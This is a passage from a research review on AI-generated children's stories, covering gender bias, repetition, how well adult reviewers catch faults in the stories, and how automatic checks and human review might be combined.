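| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
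| OLMo3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

When people gave the animal a gender, they made it male about 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the models. More than half of the models' few female animals were cats, and only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. GPT-5.1 chose male animals more often than the older GPT-4o, so the problem did not shrink with every release.

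Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have tried to reduce bias by training models to avoid gender. They argue that this neutrality can hide that bias, because female characters nearly vanish while male ones remain. They couldn't confirm the cause because they had no access to how the companies trained their models. Still, a parent may see nothing wrong with calling a character "it", and can easily say "she" when reading aloud.

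The comparison with people is inexact because the survey went to readers of The Pudding, a data-journalism site, and used only the river version. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the gap was nearly fivefold instead of the sixfold that Finkley and colleagues report. The prompt also didn't mention children, and a full bedtime story might turn out differently. But if the river figures held, a family that read 20 of the models' animal stories would have a 57% chance of never meeting a female lead, compared with about 6% for stories by the people surveyed.

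Other differences are too small to notice even in a careful reading of a single story. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Across the 62,873 stories they analysed, those for sons used 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about warmth and relationships than those for daughters. In a 150-word story, that is less than half a word more of the first kind and about half a word less of the second. The balance shifted in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories.

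But counting words doesn't show what the characters do. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements of warmth agreed fairly well with the word counts, but their judgements of agency hardly did. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their main result as a difference in vocabulary. They didn't measure any effect on children.

Some stereotypes are easier to recognise. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages with three fairly small models. Stories from one model, Qwen-3-8B, more often mentioned forests and rivers when they were about boys, and kitchens and gardens when they were about girls. Working-class children were more often "diligent" and wealthy ones more often "creative". Another model's gender patterns in English were quite unlike those in several other languages, so a developer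 who has checked only the English stories can't assume that the Swahili ones are similar.

A parent may notice a stereotype in a single story if it doesn't fit their own child. Holmes reported that Gemini Storybook drew fair-skinned children unless the user asked otherwise. A parent of a fair-skinned child might never notice this default, though a parent of a dark-skinned child would see it on the first page.

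### The same story again

A repetitive story can seem fresh to anyone who hasn't read others like it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of them. The words, which include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, are uncommon in published fiction. Lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians also recur. Hamilton and Mimno trace the repeated words to preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use to train a model after it has learned from ordinary text.

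Asking for another version may not produce a very different story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories written from prompts on Reddit. A single AI story could resemble a human one, but the AI stories were much more like each other than the human stories were. Telling the models what to avoid or turning up the randomness made little difference. Both studies looked at general fiction, so children's stories may repeat different things.

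Model-written stories for young children show signs of repetition. Landymore (2026), in *AI-Generated Children's Stories Contain Bizarre Patterns*, quotes Finkley's comment in a University of Washington statement that the animal stories kept returning to tropes such as a wise old owl who gathers the other animals around a fire. Sam, Pam, mats, pigs and farms kept coming up in the stories by Shen and colleagues' models. Some of the stories also reused one place name but put it in a different US state each time.

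Repetition can suit young children, since beginning readers need simple words like "Sam" and "mat", and many children ask for the same story every night. It's a bigger problem when a tool is supposed to offer something new each time. In the StoryEcho trial, one parent found the four story frameworks "somewhat repetitive" after several sessions, and the child had lost some interest by the end.

An adult can probably reduce repetition more by changing the request than by correcting the draft. Shen and colleagues attributed much of the repetition in their Llama stories to the few keywords they had used to generate them. The GPT-4o stories, which came from more varied keywords, were less repetitive, although the difference between the two models may also have contributed.

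## What do reviewing adults catch, and what do they miss?

In trials of AutiHero, StoryEcho and AdaptED Stories, parents and practitioners who reviewed AI-written stories corrected unnatural wording, objected to pictures that didn't fit, and occasionally caught something unsafe or untrue. But nobody knew how many faults the stories contained, so we can't tell what share the adults caught.

### What parents changed in AutiHero

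Sixteen parents of autistic children aged 7 to 12 used AutiHero at home for two weeks. Each parent made between 6 and 26 stories, for a total of 218, and the parents revised the title or page text of 58 of them (27%). According to Lee and colleagues, five parents replaced words that didn't sound like natural conversation, and four, including one of those five, replaced expressions they wouldn't expect in a children's book. Another parent regenerated pictures that didn't match the characters.

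Nobody on that list removed a frightening event or corrected a fact. The stories may have had few such problems, because they were about everyday matters such as washing hands or keeping quiet in the library, and the software had already rejected drafts that failed its checks. The stories were translated into Korean after those checks, which probably explains why so many edits were about phrasing. But parents may also have missed some faults, or corrected them without telling the researchers.

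The 160 stories with unedited text are harder to interpret, because the lack of edits has several possible explanations. A parent may have read the story closely and liked it, noticed a problem and decided it didn't matter, or opened the story for the first time with the child beside them.

The count also treats a changed word in the title the same as a rewritten page. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, measures how much people edit a text rather than how much they say they trust it. A similar measure for AutiHero would show how much work the parents did, but not how many faults they overlooked.

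### What families found in StoryEcho

The StoryEcho trial lasted 14 days and involved 26 families with picky eaters aged 3 to 6. The researchers randomly assigned 13 families to the full system and 13 to a simpler version, which also generated picture books about food. In interviews, caregivers pointed out a picture of a child near a boiling pot and an inaccurate description of winter melon.

*StoryEcho* describes two faults, but caregivers rejected more material than that. One said, "I looked through it every time," and sometimes generated a story again because it didn't seem good. The paper doesn't explain what was wrong with the rejected versions, so the two faults aren't a full count of those the families found.

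After each session, caregivers answered two questions about review and inappropriate content, and their answers could have given a better count. The appendix explains how to score them, but the researchers don't report how many caregivers answered yes to either question. They also asked only the 13 families with the full system, although the other children also read AI-generated books.

Even a full set of answers would not have recorded every problem accurately. On inappropriate content, a caregiver could report a clear problem that made them regenerate the story or stop using it, a minor problem that didn't affect use, or no problem. A caregiver who saw a clear problem but used the story anyway, perhaps because the child was already waiting, had no accurate answer to choose. A caregiver who overlooked a problem would answer "no", as would one whose story had none.

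The parents generally reported no severe or lasting distress in their children. This is mildly reassuring about frightening content, because parents can usually tell when a 4-year-old is terrified. It doesn't show whether the stories contained factual errors, since a child who learns something false has no reason to be upset.

### What professionals noticed in AdaptED Stories

Two therapists reviewed 21 stories from AdaptED Stories under much better conditions than a parent has at bedtime. Both practised applied behaviour analysis, a behavioural therapy often used with autistic children, and had two to five years' experience. They had each story's title and intended situation, and scored it from 1 to 5 on a list of criteria. Average scores ranged from 4.69 to 4.90 for the text and from 4.76 to 4.95 for the pictures.

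A high average can hide a serious fault. With two people rating 21 stories, each criterion gets 42 scores. If 41 of them were 5 and the other was 1, the average would still be 4.90. The therapists gave an average of 4.76 for how well the pictures matched the text, even though one picture in the zoo story left out the lions.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the scores. A story called "Talking to Elders" was pleasant and well written, but one therapist noticed that it never explained how to talk to elders, for instance by speaking politely or listening. One therapist objected to the phrases "no bite" and "no hit" in a story about playing safely with a younger sibling. These phrases describe what the child shouldn't do but not what to do instead, which some children may find harder to follow.

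In the barbershop story, one therapist thought the people in the background could look like they were mocking the boy in the chair. The page describes people "chatting and laughing", so the image model had arguably followed the text.

Enkhjargal and colleagues attribute each of these three comments to one evaluator and don't say whether the other agreed. If the other therapist didn't share a complaint, an experienced reviewer with a checklist either missed or didn't mind something a colleague considered wrong.

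Seven other practitioners tried the whole system in video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, thinking aloud as they worked. They said the text needed little editing and rated it 4.57 out of 5 and the pictures 4.14. One practitioner noticed that a story set in a supermarket suddenly moved outside, and that in a story about playing with friends at a new school, the main character stood in the middle of the room while two other children played. Another thought a school looked American, though the practitioners and their pupils were in the United Arab Emirates.

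The test probably made the reviewers more attentive than usual, because a researcher was listening and no child was waiting. But the pupils were invented, so the reviewers couldn't draw on what they knew about a real child. Enkhjargal and colleagues asked for opinions of the stories and didn't check what the practitioners had overlooked.

### Why these counts give no detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires both the number of faults present and the number noticed. The field trials provide, at best, the number noticed. StoryEcho describes two faults in 91 sessions (13 families with seven sessions each), or about 2% of sessions. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.3% to 8%.

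The sessions weren't independent. Each household used seven stories, which shared a main character and could feature the same food more than once, and a careful parent would be more likely to find faults in all of them. Counting families instead of sessions gives 2 out of 13, or 15%, with an interval from about 2% to 45%.

Both calculations estimate how often caregivers find and report a fault, but not how often they miss one. Each main story had 12 pages, so the 91 sessions involved about 1,092 pages if every session used a new story. The table shows what share of all faults the two noticed ones would be under different assumptions about how many pages were faulty.

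| Assumed share of faulty pages | Faults present | Detection rate if caregivers noticed two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | About 2 | Over 90% |
| 1 in 100 | About 11 | 18% |
| 1 in 20 | About 55 | 4% |

The trial is compatible with every row of the table. A low count could come from excellent stories or from inattentive reviewers, so it can't show that a tool is safe. The counts also can't be used to rank the tools, because they measure different things. AutiHero's 27% includes every change of wording that a parent made in a text box, while StoryEcho's 2% covers two problems that came up in interviews.

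Researchers could estimate the missing number by having two adults review the same stories separately. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals live in an area: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For stories, the calculation is:

estimated faults present = (found by the first adult × found by the second) ÷ found by both

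Suppose one parent finds six faults, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 faults. The first parent would have found 60% of them and the second 50%, and both would have missed the same two faults.

The two therapists rated the same 21 AdaptED stories, as this method requires, but Enkhjargal and colleagues don't publish a separate list of faults from each. The method also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, two adults will tend to spot the same obvious faults and overlook the same subtle ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate overstates how well they review.

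### Is the snake's secret a fault?

People have to agree on what a fault is before they can count faults. A good test case is in the farm story by Lesner and colleagues, where Sammy the snake tells Pablo about the shortcut to victory, "it's a secret, so don't tell anyone!"

A parent who reviewed only the media galleries would miss both this line and the button the child has to press. It is the only button in the scene, and its text has Pablo trusting Sammy and ignoring his friends' warnings, so the child can't choose to tell the friends instead. A parent who read the text might also notice that no friend warns Pablo anywhere in the scene.

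A reviewer could reasonably call the line a fault. A stranger offers a prize, asks for secrecy and leads the hero to a hidden place, which closely resembles what many parents warn their children about. A 4-year-old playing the story has to press the button that sends Pablo along. If Pablo goes on to win, he is rewarded for keeping the secret.

But children's stories have long had tricksters, and the narrator makes it fairly clear that Sammy can't be trusted, calling him sneaky and mentioning "the trouble that awaited" Pablo. If Pablo gets into trouble and learns that he should have told his friends, the lesson depends on the secret. A parent who deleted it to make the page safer might leave the story without a point.

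So the answer depends on the ending, and the structure that Lesner and colleagues use can produce 32 endings. They print only the first three scenes of this story, and about a dozen more follow on each path. The secret could backfire on one path and win Pablo a medal on another, so a parent who read one path to the end might approve a line that is bad advice in another.

For a 4-year-old, the cautious choice is to change the line to something like "Quick, before the others get there!", which keeps the temptation without the secrecy. A parent of a 7-year-old might prefer to keep the original line and ask the child what Pablo should have done. Both choices are sensible, but the parent has to read the text to make either one.

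Parents won't all agree on what to change in a story. In the AutiHero trial, two parents wanted the stories to show more dramatic consequences of risky behaviour, such as injuries, which other parents might well have removed. A detection rate that included such passages would partly measure taste rather than attention, so researchers need faults that nearly every adult would want to fix once somebody pointed them out.

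### Why adults miss faults

#### Missing material

Omissions are hard to notice, even for an adult who reads every word on the page. The zoo picture lacked the lions, "Talking to Elders" lacked the advice, and Pablo's scene lacked the friends' warnings.

Some of the closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors check notes drafted by software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

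*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 notes drafted by a language model. The researchers found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians produced final notes with the model's help. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in.

This is a real detection rate, because the researchers knew the fault was there and how many people had the chance to correct it. But it covers only one fault and six people. Five of the six corrected the fault, a rate of 83% with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to nearly 100%.

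The omissions are less clear-cut. When the physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items as the model in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers concluded that the missing details probably weren't critical to safety. That is plausible, but the overlap would be the same if doctors and the model tended to miss the same things.

A doctor can compare a note with the patient's record, but a parent has no such record for a made-up story about a panda. A parent can compare a Social Story about a haircut with the real barbershop, or look up whether a melon has smooth skin, but only if it occurs to them to check. I would be surprised if parents matched these doctors' results on facts and omissions. They may do better at predicting what will frighten their own child.

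#### Trusting the software

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause: accepting something wrong that the software produced, and failing to notice a problem that the software missed. A parent who half-remembers that whales aren't fish might still trust an AI-generated story that says they are. Another might skim the pictures because the app has already run a safety check, and miss a child standing next to a boiling pot.

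*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at 3.9%. Most parents presumably resemble the public more than the cadets. However, the experiment tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they overlooked faults, so the 9.0% rate is not an estimate of the share of bad pages a parent would miss.

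People may also be less careful when the outcome doesn't matter to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

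This is good news for parents, who care about the result and know the child best, but it applies less well to subjects they know little about. A parent who understands their daughter's nightmares may know little about marine biology, and the same story can require knowledge of both.

Knowing that AI wrote a story could also make an adult stricter. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators favoured texts labelled as human-written over identical texts labelled as AI-generated. But a sceptical parent might complain about the robotic style on every page and still miss the story's other faults.

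#### Effort and haste

Adults sometimes leave errors uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors.

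The task was very different from reading a picture book, but effort seems likely to have a similar effect there. Some StoryEcho caregivers complained about the work and waiting when they regenerated a story.

A text box would make corrections quick, which would help parents who notice errors but leave them in. Parents who never see the errors would need a different remedy.

Reading the story needn't take long. StoryEcho's main stories have 12 pages of 60 to 80 Chinese characters each. At an assumed 240 characters a minute, a parent could read the words in three to four minutes, plus a little longer for the pictures. Finding that time before the child wants the story is harder. One StoryEcho parent had to generate stories in advance because they weren't ready "when I wanted to read it".

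Parents who used AutiHero liked making stories on their phones in spare moments, such as while waiting during a child's therapy session. But a small screen in a waiting room isn't ideal for noticing what is happening in the background of a picture.

Reviewing many stories can take professionals a lot of time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, a teacher with 20 personalised stories would need an hour and a half. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) concludes that, for young people's AI in general, human review can make up for unreliable automatic judgements but shifts substantial time and cost onto caregivers, teachers and service providers. Enkhjargal and colleagues warn that practitioners under time pressure may accept drafts without enough scrutiny, though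 they didn't measure how often this happens.

#### A long run of good stories

Adults probably review stories less attentively when they haven't found problems in earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Parents who used AutiHero made nearly 14 stories each on average, and after a dozen harmless stories, a parent has little reason to expect a problem in the next.

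Lee and colleagues report the total number of edited stories but not whether parents edited fewer in the second week. Fewer edits could mean that parents had stopped paying attention or that they had learned to write better requests. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many faults the stories contained in each week.

Adults who read every page carefully would still miss the shortage of female animals that Finkley and colleagues found, because that omission is spread over dozens of stories. Parents do notice some patterns eventually, as five of the 16 did with AutiHero's fixed plot, but they couldn't have corrected the plot by editing a page.

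### A test with planted faults

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors for them to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

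No people reviewed those papers, so the percentages don't apply to parents. But researchers could use the same method with parents by taking clean stories and changing one thing in some of them, as in these invented examples.

| Kind of fault | Clean page | Page with a planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous act in a picture | A child stirs a salad at the table | The child reaches across a lit stove |
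| Factual error | A whale comes up to breathe | A whale breathes through its gills |
| Picture that contradicts the text | The text and picture both have a red boat | The boat in the picture is blue |
| Frightening event | A fox hides Rabbit's hat | The fox tells Rabbit that her mother is never coming back |
| Missing step | A girl stops at the kerb, looks both ways and crosses with her father | The girl and her father cross without stopping |

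Suppose 40 parents of children aged 3 to 6 each prepare 20 stories at home over two weeks, using an ordinary story app. Two of each parent's stories have one planted fault each. The faults have to be fairly rare, because parents who found one in every other story would soon start looking for them. Even two in 20 may be more than a good tool would produce.

The software would save the parent's edits and comments, then replace the altered story with a clean copy before the child could open it, so that no child sees a planted fault. Parents would agree in advance to a study in which some stories might contain deliberate mistakes, but would not know how many or what kind. This warning would probably make them more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate would be somewhat higher than normal.

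After each story, the researchers would ask whether the parent had noticed anything wrong, including anything they had decided to leave. This would separate the faults parents overlooked from those they saw and tolerated. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the researchers would need to count them, because a parent who rejected every story would catch every planted fault but leave the child with no stories.

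Some apparent false alarms would turn out to be real faults. Several adults should check the clean stories beforehand, but they will miss things too, for the reasons above. If a parent complains about a supposedly clean page, the researchers should have someone else judge the complaint before they count it as a false alarm.

The 40 parents would review 800 stories with 80 planted faults. If they noticed half of the faults, the 95% interval would be roughly 39% to 61%, and somewhat wider once the researchers allowed for some parents being more careful than others. That would be enough to tell whether parents catch most faults or only a few, but not to compare the five kinds of fault, with only 16 examples of each. For similar precision on each kind, the researchers would need about 200 parents.

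Researchers could also use the same test to check the explanations for missed faults. They could let half of the parents edit by hand and make the others regenerate the whole story, then compare how many noticed faults each group fixed. They could place one fault in the first few stories and one near the end to see whether attention falls. They could also give some parents only the pictures and music, as in the galleries of Lesner and colleagues, to find out how much they miss without the words.

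A measured detection rate would make the field counts more useful. If parents in the test noticed half of the dangerous pictures, the one that a StoryEcho parent found would suggest that the trial had about two. An estimate from a single picture is very rough, but a larger trial could use the same calculation.

The result would depend heavily on which faults were planted. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and invented story faults could also be easier to spot than the ones models produce. Researchers could reduce this problem by reusing real faults, such as the boiling pot, the winter melon, the missing lions and the laughing customers at the barbershop.

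## How should automatic checks and adult review be combined?

An automatic check can throw out bad drafts before an adult reads them. The checks that researchers have tried on children's stories mostly measure whether a story follows its instructions and is easy enough to read. They work best as a first pass, with an adult still reading every page. How much it helps to combine them depends on whether the checks and the adult miss different faults.

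### What software can check first

In the board game YOLI, children aged 3 to 6 choose tiles for a story's main character (such as a cat), place (a kitchen), mood (happiness), important object (a black dress) and activity. A language model then writes a story around the tiles and adds a surprise, such as a visit from Santa Claus. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, Valdivia and Burelli (2026) added a second model as an editor. It scores the draft and gives reasons, which the writing model uses to revise the story.

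They tested this on about 1,000 combinations of tiles, without children. Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, was always the writer, and five models each worked separately as its editor. Average scores rose with all five editors, with the biggest gain after the first revision.

| Editor | First version | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 82% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 82% | 87% |
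| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 79% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 81% | 86% |

These scores may overstate the improvement. From the second version on, the editor's prompt labeled the story as a revision and included the editor's earlier comments and a question about whether the new version was better. An editor with that information might raise the score of a story that had hardly changed. In the only human check, which was informal, two professional writers and a YOLI designer thought the process did make the stories more coherent and faithful to the tiles.

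The editor's rubric also leaves out safety. It gives points for including each element and describing it clearly, so a story in which the happy cat puts on the black dress and dances on a hot stove could get full marks. A teacher supervises the game, but Valdivia and Burelli describe the finished story going straight to a computer voice, with no step for the teacher to read it first.

Shen and colleagues tried to prevent faults by training the model that writes the stories. They fine-tuned three models with 8 billion parameters each on stories written by large models, which cost much more to run. The training stories followed 129 phonics lessons. In the most successful version, software scored each training story on five measures, including reading difficulty and offensive language, and stories that scored better counted for more in training.

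To measure difficulty, the researchers used the Spache formula, which relies on a list of words that young readers usually know:

grade = 0.141 × (words per sentence) + 0.086 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.839

A story with eight-word sentences scores about 2.4 if 5% of its words are unfamiliar and about 3.3 if 15% are. After ordinary training, the three models' stories averaged 4.05, 3.52 and 2.83. The weighted training lowered these averages to 2.71, 2.56 and 2.34, compared with 3.31 for GPT-4o.

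That is a clear improvement on the formula, but the researchers used the same measures to weight the training and to judge the results. They also tested the models on the lessons used in training, and no teachers or children rated the stories.

One of the stories that Shen and colleagues print as a good example has a fault that none of the five measures would catch. Pam and Pat go to the zoo, walk up to a monkey and hand it a banana. The words are short and nobody is rude, but most zoos forbid visitors to feed the animals, and a parent planning a zoo trip might well change that page. Shen and colleagues recommend both automatic filtering and adult oversight.

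Pictures are harder to check. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used software to add an error to each of a set of good pictures, such as a blue car where the request said red, or a shadow pointing towards the light. They did the same with written answers about pictures, and people confirmed that the errors were real. In some tests the models failed to penalise more than half of the altered items, and they did worse on the pictures than on the written answers. Newer models may do better.

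The models were most reliable when they compared the good and altered versions of a picture side by side, and least reliable when they scored one version alone. A story tool usually has only one version of each picture, so it would have to use the least reliable method. The models also sometimes described an error correctly in their comments without lowering the score, so a tool should show the parent the comments as well as the score.

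Software can check a story's pictures for consistency by comparing them across pages. *Audit & Repair* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes a description of every picture in a story, compares the descriptions, and flags changes in a character or object. That could catch a fault like the changing pattern on Max's clothes in AutiHero. It might not catch a child standing next to a boiling pot, because the pot could look the same on every page.

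### How many faults get through?

Suppose a share p of the pages a model produces are faulty, and an adult notices a share d of the faults. The adult regenerates every page on which they notice a fault, and each new page also has probability p of being faulty. Assume for now that the adult never rejects a clean page.

Each new page has three possible outcomes:

- The page is clean and the adult accepts it, with probability 1 − p.
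- The page is faulty but the adult misses the fault and accepts it, with probability p(1 − d).
- The page is faulty and the adult notices, with probability pd. The adult then asks for another page, which has the same three possible outcomes.

The adult accepts a share 1 − pd of the pages they read. The share of accepted pages that are still faulty is therefore:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If each page of a 12-page story has a 2% chance of a fault (p = 0.02), the chance of at least one fault in the story is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%, without review. If an adult reviews the story and notices 70% of faults (d = 0.7), the share of faulty pages falls to 0.006 ÷ 0.986, or about 0.6%, and the chance of a fault in the story falls to about 7%. A family that read a new story every night for a month would come across about two faulty stories instead of six or seven.

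Both inputs are invented, so the table shows the chance of at least one fault in a 12-page story under other assumptions.

| Detection rate | If 2% of pages are faulty | If 1% of pages are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| 30% | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Halving the fault rate roughly halves the risk, whatever share of faults a parent catches. An automatic check or a better-trained model can therefore help both careful and careless parents, provided that the remaining faults are no harder to notice.

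In practice, the detection rate depends on how obvious the fault is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. If parents are similar, most of the faults left after review will be subtle, and parents will find fewer of them on a second reading than the formula predicts.

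The formula also assumes that adults fix everything they notice. If a parent notices 70% of faults but leaves half of those unfixed, d is 0.35 rather than 0.7, and the chance of a fault in the finished story is about 15% instead of 7%.

False alarms matter too, because they remove clean pages. If the adult in the example also rejected half of the clean pages, the share of accepted pages that are faulty would double, from about 0.6% to 1.2%. The same applies to an automatic filter, and some filters are very strict. The classifier built for PG-Story flagged about half of ChatGPT's children's stories.

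### Replacing a page or the whole book

Under these assumptions, regenerating one page leaves the same risk as regenerating the whole story. Either way, the adult stops only after reading all 12 pages of the current version without noticing a fault, and each page has the same chance of containing a fault that the adult missed.

Adults have less to read if they can replace single pages instead of the whole story. In the example, the adult notices a fault in about 16% of first drafts. They read an average of 12.2 pages per finished story if they can replace single pages, and 14.2 if they have to replace the whole story and read each version to the end. With a worse model that makes a fault on 10% of pages, the averages are 12.9 and 28.7. A parent reading a third version at bedtime will probably pay less attention than to the first, so regenerating the whole story may be riskier in practice,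 even though the formula gives the same answer for both methods.

Parents using StoryEcho couldn't regenerate a single page on its own, so they had to wait as well as reread. *StoryEcho* warns that waiting could interrupt parents' time with their children and make the children less engaged, but it doesn't report how long parents waited. Caregivers seem to have found this tolerable, since they gave the system an average of 86.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

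*StoryState* (Sarkar, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what page-level regeneration saves. Its software keeps a written record of each character's appearance, the book's style and each page's content. To change one page, it updates the record and redraws only the affected pages. The researchers tested the software on 192 ten-page storybooks, with and without page-level regeneration.

| | With page-level regeneration | Without it |
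|---|---|---|
| Pages changed per edit | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| Time per edit | 74 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Visual consistency (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When the tool could not regenerate a single page, correcting one picture changed almost all of them. Even when it could, an edit sometimes changed more than one page, so the tool should mark every changed page.

Some faults are part of the plot, and fixing them takes more than replacing one page. For example, a snake might persuade the hero to keep a secret, and the hero might win a prize for keeping it.

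### Why a second check may add little

Suppose an automatic check catches half of all faults and an adult catches 70%. If the adult is just as good at finding the faults the check misses, the two together catch 85%, and the chance of a fault in the 12-page story falls from about 7% to 3.6%. But if the check catches only faults the adult would have caught, the total stays at 70%. The check then saves the adult some work but makes the finished story no safer.

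In Litvak's test with planted errors, the AI systems missed different things and together caught more than the best one did alone, which gives some reason for optimism. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different kind of checker doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that score text against a rubric. The two kinds made many of the same errors, and using one after the other brought only small gains.

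A developer should be wary of using the same model to write a story and to check it. In the YOLI simulation, the highest final score came from Gemma 2 2B editing its own work. Valdivia and Burelli considered whether the model was favouring its own stories, and concluded from reading examples that the detailed rubric had limited this bias. Having an outside reader judge the stories would test that conclusion better than their own reading did.

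The most useful automatic checks would look for what adults tend to miss. Software could list everything the text places in a scene and check whether each item is in the picture, which might have caught the missing lions in the zoo story. It could also count the female characters in a family's last 50 stories, which parents are unlikely to do. Omissions will still be hard to detect, though, as they were for the systems in Litvak's test.

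### Templates and libraries

A fixed template, such as one of StoryEcho's four frameworks, lets an expert review a story's structure once, before any family uses it. The model then fills in the details within known limits, so the parent has less to worry about in the plot. Both faults that StoryEcho's caregivers described, the boiling pot and the winter melon, occurred in stories built on these frameworks, so each page still needs checking even when the template is sound. Templates also make stories more alike, as one StoryEcho parent complained.

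A library goes further by storing finished stories that somebody has approved. For YOLI, a developer could generate one story for each of the 1,000 or so combinations in the simulation and pay people to read them all. Reading them would take about 50 hours at three minutes each. Children would still choose the tiles, but they would hear the same story whenever they chose the same tiles.

Libraries can also improve with use. If three adults each noticed 70% of faults independently, together they would notice about 97%. Real readers tend to miss some of the same faults, so the true figure would be lower, but a story that hundreds of families have read is still a safer choice than a newly generated one. This works only if readers can report faults and somebody corrects the stored copy.

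In the usability test by Enkhjargal and colleagues, practitioners rated the relevance of the stories in the AdaptED Stories library at 4.42 out of 5. But practitioners' own new stories also go into that library, so a story in it may not have had several readers.

Personalising a library story also undoes some of the earlier review, because the model rewrites the text and draws new pictures with the child as the main character. The tool could highlight every sentence that differs from the approved version. This comparison is exact, unlike using a model to flag pages that look doubtful.

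### Flags on doubtful pages

Some tools could use an automatic check to flag doubtful pages, so that the adult knows where to look. Adults may then pay less attention to the other pages, and there is some evidence for this. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), AI help generally made people more accurate at finding defects in video games. But when the AI wrongly classified a defect, only 20.3% of the testers' answers were right, compared with 32.2% when they worked without it, which is consistent with automation bias. Giving testers extra background knowledge along with the AI's help raised the 20.3% figure to 27.4%.

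Whether flags help depends on how carefully the adult still reads the unflagged pages. Suppose an adult without flags notices 70% of faults. A check then flags 60% of the faulty pages, and the adult catches 90% of the faults on those pages because they read them carefully. If they read the rest as well as before, they catch 82% of all faults. If they skim the rest and catch only 30% of the faults there, the total drops to 66%, which is worse than having no flags. In this example, the flags help only if the adult catches more than 40% of the faults on unflagged pages.

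A simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), also supports checking what the software hasn't flagged. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised this to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought just 21 jurisdictions to the target, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

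For a picture book, the safest arrangement is probably to hide the software's flags until the adult has read the whole story once. The adult forms their own opinion of every page, then looks again at the flagged pages. Each flag should give a specific reason, such as "The text mentions lions, but the picture may not show any." For a 12-page book, the second look adds perhaps a minute.

Nobody has tested this arrangement with parents. Researchers could plant faults in stories, then show half of the parents the flags from the start and the other half only after a first reading. The most important result would be how many faults each group found on the unflagged pages.

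## What can an adult review when the story changes as the child speaks?

Some tools use live generation, which means the software writes part of the story or conversation during the session, in response to what the child has just said or done. A parent can't review that part before the session because it hasn't been written yet.

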